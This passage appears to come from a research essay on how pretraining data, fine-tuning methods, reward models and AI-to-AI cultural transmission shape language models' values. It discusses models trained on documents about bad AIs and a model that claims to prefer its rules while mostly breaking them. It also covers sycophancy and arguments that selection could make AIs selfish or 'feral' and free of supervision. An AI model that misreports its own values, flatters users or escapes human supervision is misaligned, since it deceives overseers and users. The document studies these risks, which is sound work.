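All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about good AIs. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, which suggests that most of the benefit of pretraining on that text remained, although the prompts before and after weren't identical.

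However, the harm didn't last in the same experiment. After post-training, the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if it appeared often in the training data. Bad examples in one corpus therefore needn't produce a worse final model, though they did find lasting harm in some versions where the documents came late in pretraining.

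A developer's corrections may also weaken with further training. According to an online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, later fine-tuning on harmless data moved models back towards the rates of misbehaviour they had shown before post-training. If this is common, a company that adapts a well-behaved model to its own business could partly undo those corrections without meaning to.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less lasting effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and left a third without this training. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training. On scenarios like those in the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic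 conversations, the good and bad documents made no consistent difference. In tests that involved carrying out tasks with tools, all three copies behaved about equally well on average.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign ships to trade routes. One model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, so the early reading had settled a question that the examples left open. The paper also shows that a small amount of conflicting evidence can override an earlier lesson.

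The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite approach. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's from 92% to 46%. A developer can therefore undo an unwanted inherited tendency with a small number of clear examples. But a few examples that reward flattery could likewise undo much of the effect of careful pretraining.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Inherited tendencies appear to matter most where later training gives no examples or ambiguous ones, and least where its examples are clear. Tice and colleagues' post-training data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language, while their scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. In the ship experiment, reading about the charter also partly helped with two rules that the later examples didn't cover. The largest model followed those rules 53% of the time,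 compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read about them.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern on artificial tasks. The researchers trained models to misbehave in one area and measured how far the misbehaviour spread to others. On the hardest task, spread rose from about 7% to 15% as pretraining included more misaligned examples, but on the easiest task it stayed between 15% and 18%. It is therefore better to treat the correction factor $c$ as a different number for each behaviour, probably high where the developer trains the behaviour directly and low where the developer overlooked it.

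### The method matters too

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' opinions on topics such as immigration changed during post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed the models' positions quickly and strongly. The next stage, which trained the models to prefer some answers to others, usually changed their positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs of answers that expressed clearly different values, this stage could change the models' positions too.

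Bhatia and colleagues' most striking result for recursive training involves WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama and Qwen models trained on it became much more neutral. For one Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The researchers think this happened because WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, post-training replaced what these models had learned in pretraining with habits inherited from an older model made by another company.

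Liu and colleagues compared how well different methods remove an existing preference. They started with eleven versions of a Llama model whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of imitation training, on a roughly balanced set of answers, brought every version close to neutral. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, kept more of the original preference. A strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become neutral.

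With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's own answers, some versions couldn't reach neutrality under any mixture, probably because an extreme model gives the same answer every time and the method has nothing better to reward. Imitation worked better, but it was among the methods that exaggerated the mixture most. Liu and colleagues also found that models passed their preferences to student models even when the students' training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

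### When the measure inherits the bias

A developer often measures values with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to score answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that these scores also depend on the language model from which the reward model started. They had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token reply to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Reward models that started from Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those that started from Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

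The team then trained its own reward models on identical preference data. The difference between Gemma and Llama was largest at the start and narrowed with training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed after that. This shows that two developers could use the same human judgements and still measure values differently, although preferring "love" to "freedom" isn't a fault.

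In the correction model, a fixed bias of this kind is part of $e$. A judge that shares the model's blind spots causes a worse problem. If the judge overlooks half of any gap, a correction that should remove half the gap removes only a quarter. With a pressure of five points, the gap then settles at 15 points instead of 5, and the developer's test would show about half of the 15-point gap.

Asking models about their values can also mislead. After the 164 conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' charter model still knew the rules, and it claimed to prefer following them to making a profit about as often as before. But the rate at which it chose to follow them had fallen by 77 points.

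### What human culture does and doesn't support

People often use human customs such as celibacy to support the idea of a cultural optimizer. El Mouden and colleagues give the idea a firmer basis. In their version of the Price equation, cultural fitness is a different quantity from genetic fitness, so a cultural process can have its own criterion. The result doesn't show that the two quantities usually conflict, or that cultural selection prevails when they do. They also argue that genes should evolve to make minds resist ideas that reduce the number of surviving children, which is a slow counterpart to a developer's correction.

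Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, doubts that human evolution tells us much about AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that evolution had an unusual two-level structure. Genes changed slightly from one generation to the next, while each brain made perhaps 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years and then lost them at death. Human abilities suddenly grew so fast because culture let people pass on some of that learning. AI training has no such neglected inner level, because developers use most of their computing power to train the model itself.

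Pope also rejects the common argument that a trained AI will abandon its training goals just as people who use contraception disregard their genes. Pope argues that the human case doesn't show this, because a modern person has a new brain that learned in modern surroundings rather than an ancient brain placed in a new setting.

This is a good argument against expecting AI to change as fast as human culture did, or to diverge as far as culture did from genes. It is a weaker argument against concerns about recursive training. Pope accepts that new feedback loops could arise across training runs, which he compares to the way human culture fed one generation's output into the next generation's "training data". He expects alignment methods to keep working through such changes, but his examples concern models' growing abilities, not values that shift gradually as models learn from one another.

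Jan Kulveit worries in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that culture carried by AIs would no longer depend on human survival. In 1856, many Xhosa people in southern Africa came to believe that if they killed their cattle, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 animals, and some 40,000 people starved. The belief died with the community that had held it. Ideas have so far needed living people to carry them, so the most destructive ones haven't lasted. An idea that spreads mainly between AIs could survive while harming people, much as a virus that lives mainly in one species can be deadly to another.

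One commenter on the essay objected that the argument proves too much, since most ideas don't depend on Xhosa people either, yet there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Another asked why such a culture would be hostile to people instead of merely indifferent. When a third asked for concrete cases, Kulveit suggested that people might come to see AIs as their rightful successors and give them resources, or plug themselves into machines that produce pleasure. The commenter replied that people already use their resources badly in many ways, and that this would be a difference of degree.

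The objection about indifference seems right, though incomplete. Without a limit, ideas can move further, but something else still has to push them in a harmful direction. In the correction model, Kulveit's argument concerns a lower $c$ and has little bearing on $s$. Models also face a limit of their own, because a developer can withdraw one that behaves badly enough, although the text it has already produced stays online.

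Alex Mallen, who warned about goals that spread between running copies, expects culture to explain a large part of what motivates AIs once they are coherent and stable enough to sustain cultural processes. He again argues from humans, who get much of what they want from culture rather than from selection among their distant ancestors. He thinks current models still accumulate errors and lose coherence over very long tasks. If he is right about the future, ideas could be copied through many rounds between developer corrections. Ten rounds that each add half a point would add up to the five-point pressure in the example.

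### Weak selection or too much of it?

The economist Robin Hanson worries about the opposite problem. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that human norms now change quickly, while selection between cultures has weakened and variety has shrunk. Cultures may therefore drift into harmful habits, with falling birth rates as his example. Digital minds would probably face much stronger selection, since people could copy them so cheaply that their wages fell to subsistence level. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes market competition among AIs could end the drift, unless people protect AIs from markets or force them to keep human values.

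One commenter asked why anyone would want more "adaptive" AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. Another pointed out that "adaptive" can refer to a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many children, or an AI that earns money for its owner, three things that don't necessarily occur together.

Critics also object to the word "drift". Nobody would call it "policy drift" if a dictator kept imposing bad ideas on a country, and the critics think one particular worldview is behind many of the harmful changes Hanson describes. The objection matters because random drift calls for larger samples and more of the original data, while a directed change calls for finding its cause. Hanson's remedy is to replace weak selection with strong selection for profit. This might cure drift by creating a cultural optimizer, because selection would then have a consistent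 direction and a criterion that no developer's constitution contains. Hanson would accept that outcome more readily than most developers, because he thinks we should let digital minds change their values about as much as people would have changed their own.

### Natural selection or domestication?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that strong competition among companies and militaries will make natural selection the main force determining which AIs have the most influence, and that it will favour selfish ones. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and AI systems have all three.

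In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that those three conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Typical natural selection works blindly on small inherited variations, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rivals and have some idea of what each change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders can select for docility even when they compete fiercely with each other. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision would be very dangerous.

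Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, find this too reassuring. They point out that a company may select for docility while the platforms that later carry its models select for engagement and virality. They also argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur and milk, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait on which human control depends. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that many selectors with different tastes are still breeders, and that their variety makes it less likely that all AIs will develop the same bad trait. He adds that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks that if a platform breeds AIs for engagement, the harm comes from human motives, as it does with cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive.

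This distinction helps answer whether AIs will become selfish, but it matters less for whether they will keep behaving as their developer intended. A trait that millions of users choose can still be one that the developer wanted to avoid. Variety among users offers little protection if most of them enjoy the trait, as most people enjoy compliments. Boudry describes today's AIs as obedient and helpful "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic", and he counts this as a result of domestication.
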